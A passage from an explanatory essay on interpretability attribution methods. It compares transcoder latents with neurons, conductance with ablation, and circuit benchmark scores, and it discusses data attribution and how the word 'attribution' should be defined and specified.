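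The latents also depend on chance. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) trained transcoders of different sizes, each twice from different random starting points. In the smallest, about 9,800 of 32,000 latents had a close match in the other run. In the largest, 22,000 of a million did. The latents that recurred were mostly those that track a single neuron of the original model. The others also failed to match how the original MLP block responds to small changes in its input. If a latent gets a high score for an output but wouldn't appear in a second training run, the score may reflect the transcoder more than the model.

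Interventions on the original model are the main check on a graph, but some of their results are guaranteed to agree with it. Suppose a graph has a chain from latent A to B to C to the output. The researchers change A's contribution to the MLP outputs over a range of layers and hold those outputs at the new values. If attention is also frozen, the direct effect on B within that range has to agree with the graph, because both come from the same decoder and encoder directions. Only the effects on C and on the output test the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the output.

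The tests are also better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. Setting latents to zero often changes too little, so the researchers set them to a negative multiple of their original value, and in some experiments they chose the range of layers with the largest effect. In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off latents one at a time. The rank correlation between the graph's influence scores and the actual effects on later latents was 0.72. When they disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The two models differed more with each further layer, especially in the size of the changes. Long chains are therefore the least reliable part of a graph, although interventions on them test the most.

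Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Joshi and colleagues add that changing a behaviour by altering one circuit doesn't show that only that circuit is responsible. The "Sacramento" result is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a representation of the state when it names the capital. It doesn't establish how much that representation contributed to "Austin" compared with the shortcut, or whether another dictionary would represent the computation with the same latents.

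## How have imprecise names misled comparisons of methods?

An imprecise name makes a comparison misleading when it covers two different quantities and the conclusion holds only if they are the same. Several well-known comparisons have this problem to some degree, although it is often hard to show that the name caused it. For example, circuits made of latents seemed to need far fewer units than circuits made of neurons, but the size of the difference depends on what counts as a neuron. This apparent advantage has been one reason to prefer latents to the neurons a model already has, even though latents require a second round of training and leave errors.

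### Which neurons were the baseline?

Marks and colleagues compared their latent circuits in Pythia-70M with neuron circuits found by the same method. Fewer than 100 latents and errors preserved most of the model's ability to match verbs to subjects, while preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. A footnote defines a neuron as any single coordinate of the model's internal vectors, "not necessarily preceded by a nonlinearity". The comparison used coordinates of the residual stream and of the outputs of attention layers and MLP blocks. It did not include the hidden units of the MLP blocks, which are what "neuron" usually means.

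An MLP block computes the activations of its hidden units. A matrix called the down-projection then mixes these activations into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. Suppose one hidden unit has an activation of 2 and the down-projection gives it the weights (1, −1, 1, −1). The unit adds (2, −2, 2, −2) to the stream. To preserve this contribution, a circuit needs only one component if its components are hidden units, but four if they are output coordinates.

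Arora, Wu and colleagues measured how much this matters in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four kinds of sentence from Marks and colleagues' test, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". For each kind, they scored units on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. The target was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the other form. They kept the highest-scoring units, set all other units of the same type to their average values, and checked how much of the logit difference remained. They also set only the circuit's units to their average values, to see whether the model lost its ability to choose the correct verb form.

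When scored with IG-activations, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues then replaced integrated gradients (IG) with RelP, the method based on relevance propagation, which needs one gradient calculation where their version of IG needed ten. With RelP, about 200 activations were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, and the gap with latents trained on MLP outputs closed. MLP activations also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs in two Gemma 2 models, and in Llama when the researchers scored units against zero instead of a contrasting sentence.

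Arora, Wu and colleagues use "completeness" in two senses. It is their name for the second test, where the ideal score is 0. In an appendix, they also prove that RelP satisfies "completeness", meaning that the scores add up to the output.

These results show that the choice of unit can change a circuit's size a hundredfold. Nobody repeated the test on Pythia-70M with MLP activations, though, so they don't show that Marks and colleagues' figure of 1,500 neurons was a hundred times too high. The figure of 200 also isn't directly comparable with the older ones. Marks and colleagues averaged everything outside the circuit, including the outputs of attention layers, while Arora, Wu and colleagues averaged only the MLP activations, so the attention heads kept working. Attention heads matter for this task, but a count of MLP neurons leaves them out. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic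 Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit in Pythia-1B in which neurons at the subject amplify its number, a single attention head carries most of that information to the verb's position, and further neurons promote or oppose the correct form.

Counts of latents can also be too low, because both studies count each error vector as a single unit.

Marks and colleagues stated their definition in a footnote, but a reader who misses it could wrongly cite their result as evidence about MLP neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues report that recent work on circuits had not used MLP activations as a baseline. They add that Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders only with neurons selected by how active they were, not by attribution. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) still use the broad definition in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, where they apply it to a benchmark that many groups share.

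The belief that neurons are a poor basis for circuits combines the claims that a circuit needs too many of them and that each one is hard to understand. The evidence from Llama and Gemma seriously weakens the first claim. The second is less settled. Raters hired by Marks and colleagues found latents significantly easier to interpret than neurons, but these were again neurons in the broad sense, so the ratings don't establish the same for MLP activations.

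Arora, Wu and colleagues offer some evidence that MLP activations can be meaningful. They repeated the Dallas example on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and found 257 high-scoring neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the groups, changing the activations changed the model's answer in the expected way. For most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

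This still leaves 234 of the 257 neurons unexplained. In the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars", the automatic description of the highest-scoring neuron at the subject was about the Portuguese word "podem". The researchers had to read the texts that affected it most to find that it also responds, with negative activations, to plural subjects in English. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

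### When ablation is the yardstick

Researchers often check neuron scores against ablation, treating both as measures of the same "importance". Shrikumar and colleagues did this in their test on handwritten digits. They reset some neurons and defined a method's error as the gap between those neurons' summed scores and the actual change in the output (the logit of the top class minus the average logit of all classes). They also tested DeepLIFT, which has two alternative rules for passing differences backwards.

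| Method | Error, first layer of filters | Error, second layer of filters |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| Activation change × gradient | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, one rule in all layers | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

Approximating the integral with a hundred steps instead of ten did not reduce the errors for conductance, which suggests that the approximation did not cause them. The likelier explanation is that conductance and resetting a group of neurons measure different things.

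The small network shows how this happens. Its output F is h1 × h2, and both neurons have a value of 1 and a reference value of 0. The table compares how much F falls when neurons are reset to 0 with the sum of those neurons' scores.

| Neurons reset | Actual fall in F | Conductance | Activation change × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

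Three quarters of the rise in F passed through h1, and resetting h1 removes all of F. Both statements are true, so the 0.25 difference in the first row isn't an error in either calculation. No complete method could match both single resets, because the two falls in F add up to 2 and a complete method's scores must add up to 1.

The table also shows that the best-performing method depends on how many neurons the researcher resets. Activation change × gradient exactly matches the effect of resetting one neuron but not both, while conductance exactly matches the effect of resetting both but not one. Dhamdhere and colleagues suspected such a bias in their own test, which switched off one filter at a time. Shrikumar and colleagues' test reset 10% of a layer, which falls between resetting one neuron and resetting all of them. They point out that a complete method's scores are only guaranteed to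 match the effect of resetting all the neurons, and they measure quality by the size of the mismatch for smaller groups.

Sometimes a mismatch does reveal an error. If a layer has only one neuron and all information passes through it, no other neuron can share the credit, so a correct contribution score must equal the effect of resetting it. Suppose the neuron's activation has risen from 0 to 1.01 and the output is ReLU(h − 1), which is 0.01. Conductance and resetting both give 0.01. The gradient is 1, so gradient × activation gives 1.01, about a hundred times too much. (Dhamdhere and colleagues use nearly the same example, but they put the activation just below 1, where the gradient would be 0 and the score correct.)

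Shrikumar and colleagues' results therefore support DeepLIFT with its default rules for predicting what happens when someone resets many neurons in the second layer. They don't show that conductance gives a worse account of how the change in the output passed through the network, though a reader who saw only the words "importance" and "error" could easily conclude that they do. Shrikumar and colleagues decline to recommend DeepLIFT in general because it lacks implementation invariance.

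### A benchmark where faithfulness can exceed 1

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, was meant to make such comparisons fairer by giving every method the same test. It covers four models and several tasks, including arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and sentences like the one about John and Mary. Each method ranks a model's components or the connections between them. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to 50%, and gives everything else the values it has on a contrasting prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

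f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to the contrasting prompt, N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and −4 for the empty circuit. A circuit with m = 2 then has a faithfulness of 6/8 = 0.75.

A circuit with m = 8 has a faithfulness of 12/8 = 1.5. This can happen if the circuit leaves out components that normally lower the logit of the right answer, such as the late MLP blocks that erase earlier contributions. In ordinary English, this circuit is less faithful than one with a score of 1, because it favors the right answer much more strongly than the model does.

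Arad and colleagues describe two ways to turn the curve of faithfulness against circuit size into a single score. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. They suggest using CPR to find components that make the model perform well, and CMD to explain what the model does, including unwanted behaviour.

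The two scores can favour different methods. In a 2025 competition based on the benchmark, one team was especially strong on CMD and another had the highest CPR scores. The second team's method, which averages the rankings of four other methods, had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 on the John and Mary task with GPT-2. A single set of circuits cannot have both scores, because a curve with an average height of 2.43 must have an average distance from 1 of at least 1.43. The two results must therefore come from different selections of components, so "the circuit" that a method finds is ambiguous unless the score is named.

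The comparison also depends on the type of component. RelP clearly beat IG on MLP activations, and Arora, Wu and colleagues also call it the best attribution method on the benchmark. But in their Llama 3.1 table, which uses attention heads and whole MLP blocks, RelP and ordinary attribution patching have the same average CMD of 0.08, and IG-inputs has 0.10.

### Training on the test's own quantity

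The highest CPR scores belong to Matryoshka Attribution, a method by Arora, Acharya and colleagues. Their average on the benchmark's private test set is 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls, because each circuit contains all the smaller ones. The method learns one score per component:

1. Start with a score of zero for every component.
2. Draw a random budget k, the number of components to keep.
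3. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. The weight for score s is σ(s + c), where σ is an S-shaped function and c is whatever constant makes the total right.
4. Run the model with each component's output blended between its normal value (weight 1) and its value on the contrasting prompt (weight 0).
5. Adjust the scores to increase the logit difference between the right answer and the other one, and repeat with a new budget and a new pair of prompts.

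For example, three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2 get weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 with a budget of 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 with a budget of 2. A component that is useful even in small circuits ends up with a high score.

The training goal is almost the same as what CPR measures. Both use the logit difference, average over circuits of many sizes and give equal weight to equal ranges of size. The main difference is that training blends components with their replacements, while the test either keeps or completely replaces each one. Conductance and the other formulas from earlier sections are not optimized for this quantity, so their lower scores on this test don't show that they measure contribution badly.

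The result still has value. The test prompts were new to the method, and Arora, Acharya and colleagues openly state what it optimises. They argue that it follows the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues to optimise directly for the task at hand. They also trained two older methods to maximise the same logit difference, and Matryoshka Attribution beat both, so the training goal alone can't explain its lead. A ranking learned on one task often worked on related tasks. Two attention heads that other researchers had already linked to arithmetic ranked highly on several arithmetic tasks.

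Arora, Acharya and colleagues themselves criticise CPR on two grounds. First, the logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for values below 1 at others. Second, large circuits dominate the area under the curve, because circuits with 50% to 100% of the components take up half its width and those with less than 1% take up under a hundredth. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because its faithfulness rises from roughly 0 to 1 over that upper half of the size range.

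They therefore propose a second measure, compactness, which is how often the right answer has a higher logit than the other answer, by any margin. It is averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. On this measure, Matryoshka Attribution beats IG or comes close behind it, depending on the type of component. A version that draws small budgets more often beats IG but has a somewhat lower CPR. The method's lead is thus much smaller on a measure that rewards small circuits.

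Neither measure tests whether a circuit behaves like the model. An average faithfulness of 5.6 means that the circuits' average distance from 1, which CMD measures, is at least 4.6, compared with about 0.74 for a random ranking. These circuits therefore reproduce the model's normal behaviour less well than random ones. The method might do well on CMD if researchers trained it to match the model's usual logit difference instead of maximising that difference. The score of 5.6 is evidence that the method finds components that strongly promote the right answer when other components are absent.

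The learned scores also mean something different from most attribution scores. They give an order in which to add components to a circuit, and don't divide up the output. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, because the constant c would cancel it out.

### Which disagreements are errors?

Users of input attribution have a related difficulty when their methods disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By "disagree" they mostly meant that the methods selected different top features, ranked them differently or gave them different signs.

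The name "feature importance" only partly misled these users. All but one said that the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME returns the weights of a linear model while SHAP divides up the prediction. But they still expected the rankings to match. One complained that the explanations "should agree on what are the most important features".

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, news text and photographs. One dataset contained seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, along with a risk rating from COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. On this dataset, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with IG. But the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other, for every type of model the researchers tested. They call this a dichotomy among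 gradient-based methods and do not explain it.

The dichotomy matches the difference between sensitivity and contribution. One of their models was a logistic regression, which computes p = σ(w1x1 + w2x2 + … + b). Its slope with respect to feature i is

∂p/∂x_i = p(1 − p) × w_i

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature, so the gradient and SmoothGrad rank features by the size of the weight w_i. Gradient × input and IG with a reference of zero rank them by the size of w_i × x_i. The two rankings can be opposite even though all four calculations are correct, as in the example of the two investments. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models make methods more likely to give "differently false explanations". That may be true, but these rankings would differ even in the simplest model they tested.

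Two methods can also give the same feature opposite signs and both be right. In the earlier model whose output climbed to 2 and then fell back to 1, the feature's contribution was positive and its slope was negative. One data scientist called it "a clear disagreement" when one method showed bankruptcy counting towards a loan refusal and another showed it counting against the refusal, but opposite signs alone don't establish a disagreement.

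Other results are harder to interpret. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between IG and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the level of detail may be responsible, because the first two methods scored large regions and the other two scored single pixels. But LIME and KernelSHAP also use the same kind of regression, whereas IG measures contribution and SmoothGrad measures sensitivity. The pairs differ both in region size and in whether their methods are of the same type, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. The distinction between sensitivity and contribution doesn't explain every result either, since the gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top 11 words on average on news text.

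A disagreement points to an error when two methods should return the same quantity. If KernelSHAP differs from an exact Shapley calculation with the same target, features and reference, KernelSHAP needs more samples or the software has a fault. IG and gradient × input should also agree on a linear model with a reference of zero, so a difference there points to an error too. Krishna and colleagues either ran the sampling methods until the scores had settled or used far more samples than usual, so sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement they found.

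Many users have no good way to tell these cases apart. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people who work with such methods pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When explanations disagreed and KernelSHAP was one of the options, they chose it 66.7% of the time. Yet the better choice depends on what the user wants to know. The gradient shows how the predicted risk would respond to a slightly longer criminal record, while a contribution score shows how much the existing record added relative to a reference defendant who has none.

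*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them, which lets developers control how much the methods disagree. This may produce models that are easier to explain, but it changes the model without establishing which explanation of the original was right. Two methods that measure different things can also disagree without there being any fault in the model.

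## Should one word cover all these methods?

Some researchers propose using "attribution" for fewer things, to avoid the bad comparisons that can result when one name covers two quantities. Others want to use the word broadly, because they think the methods have enough in common to belong in one framework.

### The case for a single framework

Zhang and colleagues argue for one framework covering feature, data and component attribution. They start with a model f and its output f(x) for an input x. Feature attribution gives each input feature x_i a score φ_i(x), data attribution gives each training example x^(j) a score ψ_j(x), and component attribution gives each component c_k a score γ_k(x). All three require a function g that assigns scores for f(x), and Zhang and colleagues write that the problems differ only in what receives the scores.

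Their main evidence is a table of methods, shortened here:

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or change items directly | Occlusion | Leave-one-out | Causal tracing |
| Average over combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| First derivatives | Gradient × input | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Second derivatives | Integrated Hessians | Influence functions | None |
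| Follow a path | Integrated gradients (IG) | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Much of this argument is sound. COAR is essentially LIME applied to components, and Ilyas worked on both COAR and datamodels, so ideas move between the columns. The weaknesses of a technique carry over too. For example, removing an input or an attention head may change little if another one makes up for it, and removing a training example may change little if the dataset contains a duplicate.

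Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for new methods in the table's empty cells. They list no second-derivative method for components, but Le Cun, Denker and Solla used one in 1989 to score single weights, with error over a training set as the target. This omission supports Zhang and colleagues' complaint that the field is fragmented, because it shows how easily researchers can miss a known method.

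The row on paths is less convincing. In IG, the path runs from a reference input to the actual one. In TracIn, it is the sequence of weights the model had during training. In attribution path patching, it is a route from one component to another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions differ, but a route through components has little in common with adding up slopes. Conductance would fit this row better.

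### Attribution to training data

Data attribution measures how a model's output depends on the examples it was trained on. People use it to find mislabelled examples and to estimate the value of data. The most direct method is leave-one-out, which means retraining the model without one example and recording how the output changes.

If a model always predicts the average of its training values, and those values are 2, 4 and 9, it predicts 5. Without the 9 it would predict 3, so the 9 has a leave-one-out score of 2. The 4 scores −0.5 and the 2 scores −1.5. These scores add up to 0, not to the prediction of 5, so leave-one-out isn't complete in the sense used for inputs.

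Retraining a large model once per example is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from derivatives. They give each example a weight in training, with 1 for normal use and 0 for removal, and take the slope at 1, as Mozer and Smolensky did for the units of a network. The estimated change in the loss on a test input when example j is removed is

∇L(x) · H⁻¹ ∇L(x^(j))

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. In the example, the slope gives the 9 a score of 4/3, compared with the true 2. The estimate is too low because removing one of three examples is a large change. For neural networks there is a further difficulty, since the derivation assumes that the loss is convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point), which it usually isn't.

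TracIn takes the dot product of the gradients for the training example and the test input at each training step and adds up the results, which avoids the Hessian matrix that influence functions use. The datamodels method retrains the model on many random subsets of the data and fits a linear model to the outputs. TRAK approximates datamodels with less compute.

### Does a shared technique mean a shared question?

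Suppose a language model completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin". Deleting the word "Ireland" tests how the same model handles a different prompt. Setting a neuron to zero tests an altered model on the same prompt. Removing an encyclopedia article from the training data and retraining tests a different model, which may differ from the original in thousands of other answers. All three methods remove something and could lower the probability of "Dublin", but they test different things, so we couldn't infer one result from another.

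UNPACK, an algorithm by Chen and colleagues, works backwards through a transformer after a single run, holding quantities such as the attention weights at their values from that run. From the same graph, it calculates which components feed which, which routes matter, and how much each token contributed. Zhang and colleagues hope for this kind of efficiency. But the three results answer different questions, so Chen and colleagues needed a separate test for each. They checked the links between components against ablation, the routes against circuits that other researchers had found, and the token scores against the effect of changing the input.

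The definition by Zhang and colleagues also requires the target to be the model's output, so it leaves out neuron-to-input attribution and most edges of an attribution graph. Replacing the output f(x) with any chosen quantity would easily fix this.

The word "attribution" also leaves open what happens to everything else when one item changes, and this gap is harder to fill. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, studies this for models whose behaviour affects the data they later receive, as in reinforcement learning. A researcher who removes one training experience can keep the later data as it was, which Rege calls replay, or let the altered model collect new data. Rege shows that the effect of the removal can have opposite signs in the two cases.

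Suppose a music app keeps a score for jazz that starts at 0. A user clicks on a jazz track, which raises the score by 1. The app then plays three more jazz tracks, and the user skips them all, which lowers the score by 3, to −2. If we remove the click but keep the three skips, the score is −3, so the click contributed +1. But without the click, the app would not have played the other three tracks and the score would have stayed at 0, so by this comparison the click contributed −2.

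The same decision arises for later heads after an ablation and for earlier words in generated text. This is a deeper similarity between the columns than the use of gradients, and a unified framework would be more useful if it made the decision explicit. Rege makes it explicit for training data by separating three choices: which item to change, what happens to later data, and which quantity to evaluate. Rege attributes most disagreement in that literature to differences in these choices rather than to poor estimates.

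### The narrow definition

Sarpong and Commey reserve "attribution" for splitting a single prediction into contributions from input features. They treat explanation as a broader category that also includes examples and rules, and interpretability as a property of the model itself. They exclude data attribution because it addresses a different question. They also exclude mechanistic interpretability, because it studies what a model computes rather than which features mattered for a prediction, and because its methods don't produce one score per feature.

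That reason applies to some of the excluded work, such as a description of what an attention head does, which is not a list of scores. But it does not apply to direct logit attribution, which splits one logit into a sum of contributions, one from each component. Apart from what receives the scores, this method fits the definition better than several methods that Sarpong and Commey include. They cover plain gradients and occlusion, although their own comparison shows that neither satisfies completeness, so neither splits a prediction into parts.

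The word would still be ambiguous if it applied only to inputs. Even for linear regression, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* derives two attributions from the same theory. It calls the coefficient global and the coefficient times the input local. Ancona and colleagues used these labels the other way round. They called the gradient, which is the coefficient in a linear model, local because it concerns small changes. The later paper calls the coefficient global because it is the same for every input.

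### Does "attribution" imply a cause?

Another objection is that the word implies more than the methods can show. In ordinary English, attributing a fire to faulty wiring means saying that the wiring caused it. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to match causal language to their evidence, using Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. The lowest rung covers claims that two things occur together, the middle rung covers claims that changing one changes the other, and the top rung covers claims that the outcome in a particular case would have been different under other conditions.

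They place feature attribution on the lowest rung because nobody intervenes on the process that generated the data. Yet they place changing a prompt and observing the output on the middle rung, and occlusion also changes an input and observes the output. The two classifications are compatible only if the first concerns the process that generated the data and the second concerns the model. Replacing the income in a loan application intervenes on the model and shows how income affects its prediction, but not whether earning more would make the applicant more likely to repay. For the model, even a gradient alone is more than a correlation, because it is derived from the model's equations and gives the exact rate at which the output changes with the input.

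Joshi and colleagues also argue that activation patching doesn't reach the top rung, because a counterfactual requires a model of what stays the same. At the level of activations, the network itself can be that model. With random sampling switched off, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see what the output would have been. Their argument is stronger for claims such as "layer 5 encodes location", because the network's equations don't specify what an activation means.

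Sarpong and Commey reject three kinds of claim they found in applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score, and that the feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. They are right to reject the claim about the underlying phenomenon, and to reject the one-unit claim for contribution scores. The claim that a feature caused the prediction is defensible for a removal score, provided the author states the replacement value and means a cause within the model.

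To measure how common overstatement is, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model, rated each claim and its method under human supervision. The wording was on a higher rung than the method for 53.5% of claims, or 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as claims of uniqueness. When seven AI models rated the same claims with a fixed prompt, the share ranged from 34% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.5 itself gave 42%. This evidence supports a wider range than the 47% to 54% that Joshi and colleagues call robust.

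The ratings also depend on what words mean, which is itself in dispute. The instructions for the raters put "encodes" on the top rung, while Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors puts it on the lowest. Researchers who train a classifier to read a concept from a model's activations could therefore write that the model "encodes" the concept and satisfy the checklist, but the raters' instructions would place that wording two rungs too high. The ratings are reasonable evidence that causal wording is often loose, but they don't establish how often.

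### How usage keeps moving

Usage can vary even within one course. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a 2026 course page from David Bau's research group, sums up attribution as "Which inputs matter?" and assigns components to the topic of circuits. But in that week's lecture, *Attribution, Tracing Influence to Inputs and Model Components*, Sarti applies the word to inputs, components and training data. Sarti's overall question is which elements motivate a model's predictions. Sarti deliberately leaves "relevance" vague because it is hard to define what makes something important to a prediction.

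The course page is also inconsistent about the boundary it sets. It lists methods for internal layers, and it suggests using attribution to find which words activate a latent, which makes the latent the target instead of the output. It warns that attribution is not causation and that high scores need to be tested by intervention, but it also counts removing a token, which is an intervention, as an attribution method.

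*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how this kind of confusion can develop. Researchers in language processing were studying neurons, attention and internal representations by 2016, and in 2018 they started a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP. In computer vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from those maps, which were facing growing criticism. When Olah's colleagues and others turned to language models in 2021, researchers in language processing were already doing similar work, but the newcomers shared much of theirs on blogs and forums that the established researchers didn't read.

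As a result, people rediscovered methods and disagreed about who had invented them. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a paper on editing facts in language models, and he classed the technique as mechanistic but not the paper. Others had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) records the counterargument that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave insights the older work had missed. It also notes that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic, although probing is older than the label.

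The name "mechanistic interpretability" was meant to exclude saliency methods, but that boundary didn't last. Attribution patching, a form of gradient × input, became a standard tool in the mechanistic community. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that "mechanistic" can now refer to causal mechanisms, to any study of a model's internals, to the work of one community or to the whole field. Much of their evidence comes from social media posts and their own sorting of papers by the authors' backgrounds, so it is better evidence of the tension than of how much work was duplicated.

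Zhang and colleagues read Saphra and Wiegreffe's history as a claim that communities give "attribution" different meanings, and they count it in favour of unification. But Saphra and Wiegreffe are writing about the word "mechanistic" and mention attribution only in passing. Their history supports the case for a shared literature more than the case for a shared definition. Zhang and colleagues also discuss two further objections. The first is that the three areas have done well separately and are easier to compare with neighbours such as pruning or data selection. The second is that their grouping by technique leaves out methods such as sparse autoencoders. They accept much of both objections but reply that the connections between the areas are still useful.

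### New names, a framework or a specification

The history of "mechanistic" is a reason to be cautious about new names, because people who never agreed to a distinction are unlikely to maintain it. The reversal of "local" and "global" shows that new labels can also conflict. Longer names made from familiar words are safer. "Neuron-to-input attribution" is only a few syllables longer and states both the target and the recipient, though a name that also stated the reference and the operation would be too long to use.

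A shared framework helps people who develop methods find ideas and known failures. It is less useful to someone reading a score, because "a gradient-based component attribution of 0.75" could still mean any of several quantities.

The remaining option is to keep the word and specify each result. Nguyen's Attribution Contract does this for generated text. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for input attribution:

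- **The question:** the model and the output to explain; what counts as a feature and how the scores are displayed; the reference.
- **The method:** what it means for a feature to be absent; the path or sampling scheme; the axioms satisfied; the approximation error.
- **The evidence:** whether the scores change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised; a measure of accuracy or stability; known failures that may apply.

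A checklist evidently doesn't guarantee a full specification, even when the people who wrote it use it. One of their examples applies IG to an image classifier. It specifies the logit of the predicted class, a blurred copy of the picture as the reference, and 200 steps along a straight line. It doesn't state whether the display keeps the signs of the scores, which is on the checklist. The omission could matter, as it may have in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments.

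For components and training data, the list also needs an item on what may respond to the change. With that item added, the list can replace most loose claims. The examples below use the small network, attention heads A and B, the model that predicts an average, and an invented loan application.

| Loose claim | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| "Neuron 12 has attribution 0.75." | As both inputs rose in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), F rose by 1, and 0.75 of that rise passed through neuron 12 (conductance). |
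| "Feature attribution found the cause of the refusal." | Replacing the applicant's income of €20,000 with the average of €35,000, and changing nothing else in the application, lowered the model's predicted risk of default from 0.40 to 0.25. |
| "Head A is responsible for 'Mary'." | On this prompt, setting head A's output to zero and letting later components respond lowered the logit of "Mary" by 0.5 (total effect). |
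| "The model got this from example 3." | Retraining the model without example 3, on otherwise unchanged data, lowered its prediction from 5 to 3. |

In the claim about neuron 12, the target is F, the recipient is the neuron, the reference is (0, 0) and the operation is conductance. The type of effect is a share of a change that has already happened. A reader of the loose version might mistake 0.75 for the effect of resetting the neuron. That effect is 1 if neuron 12 is h1.

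The loan claim describes how the model's prediction changes when the applicant's income (the recipient) is replaced (the operation) with the average income (the reference). Calling income "the cause" also suggested that it was the only one, but replacing the applicant's debts might have lowered the predicted risk just as much.

For head A, the reference is zero and the operation is ablation. Someone who wanted to explain the logit rather than edit the model could report the direct effect, which is 2. A reader can't tell from the word "responsible" which effect was chosen. The claim about example 3 compares two trained models, so its reference is a dataset rather than an input. If the model had collected its own data, the claim would also have to state whether the later data stayed the same.

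These sentences are two to five times as long as the originals, and a paper full of them would be tiring to read. But most papers use one or two specifications throughout, so a researcher can state each once and then write "attribution score". Describing the target, recipient, reference and operation takes no further computation, because the researcher already chose them to run the calculation. The items on evidence do, because the researcher has to test the method on randomised weights or training labels, and checking a data attribution score can mean retraining the model.

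Some uses don't need this much detail. A rough ranking is enough for a researcher who is choosing a few components out of thousands to examine more closely, and Sarti's vague definition is a sensible start for students who don't yet know the alternatives. The detail becomes necessary when someone compares two scores, predicts the effect of a change or gives the result to people who can't inspect the code. "Attribution" can cover the whole family of methods, as "average" covers the mean and the median, but readers still need to know which method produced a score.
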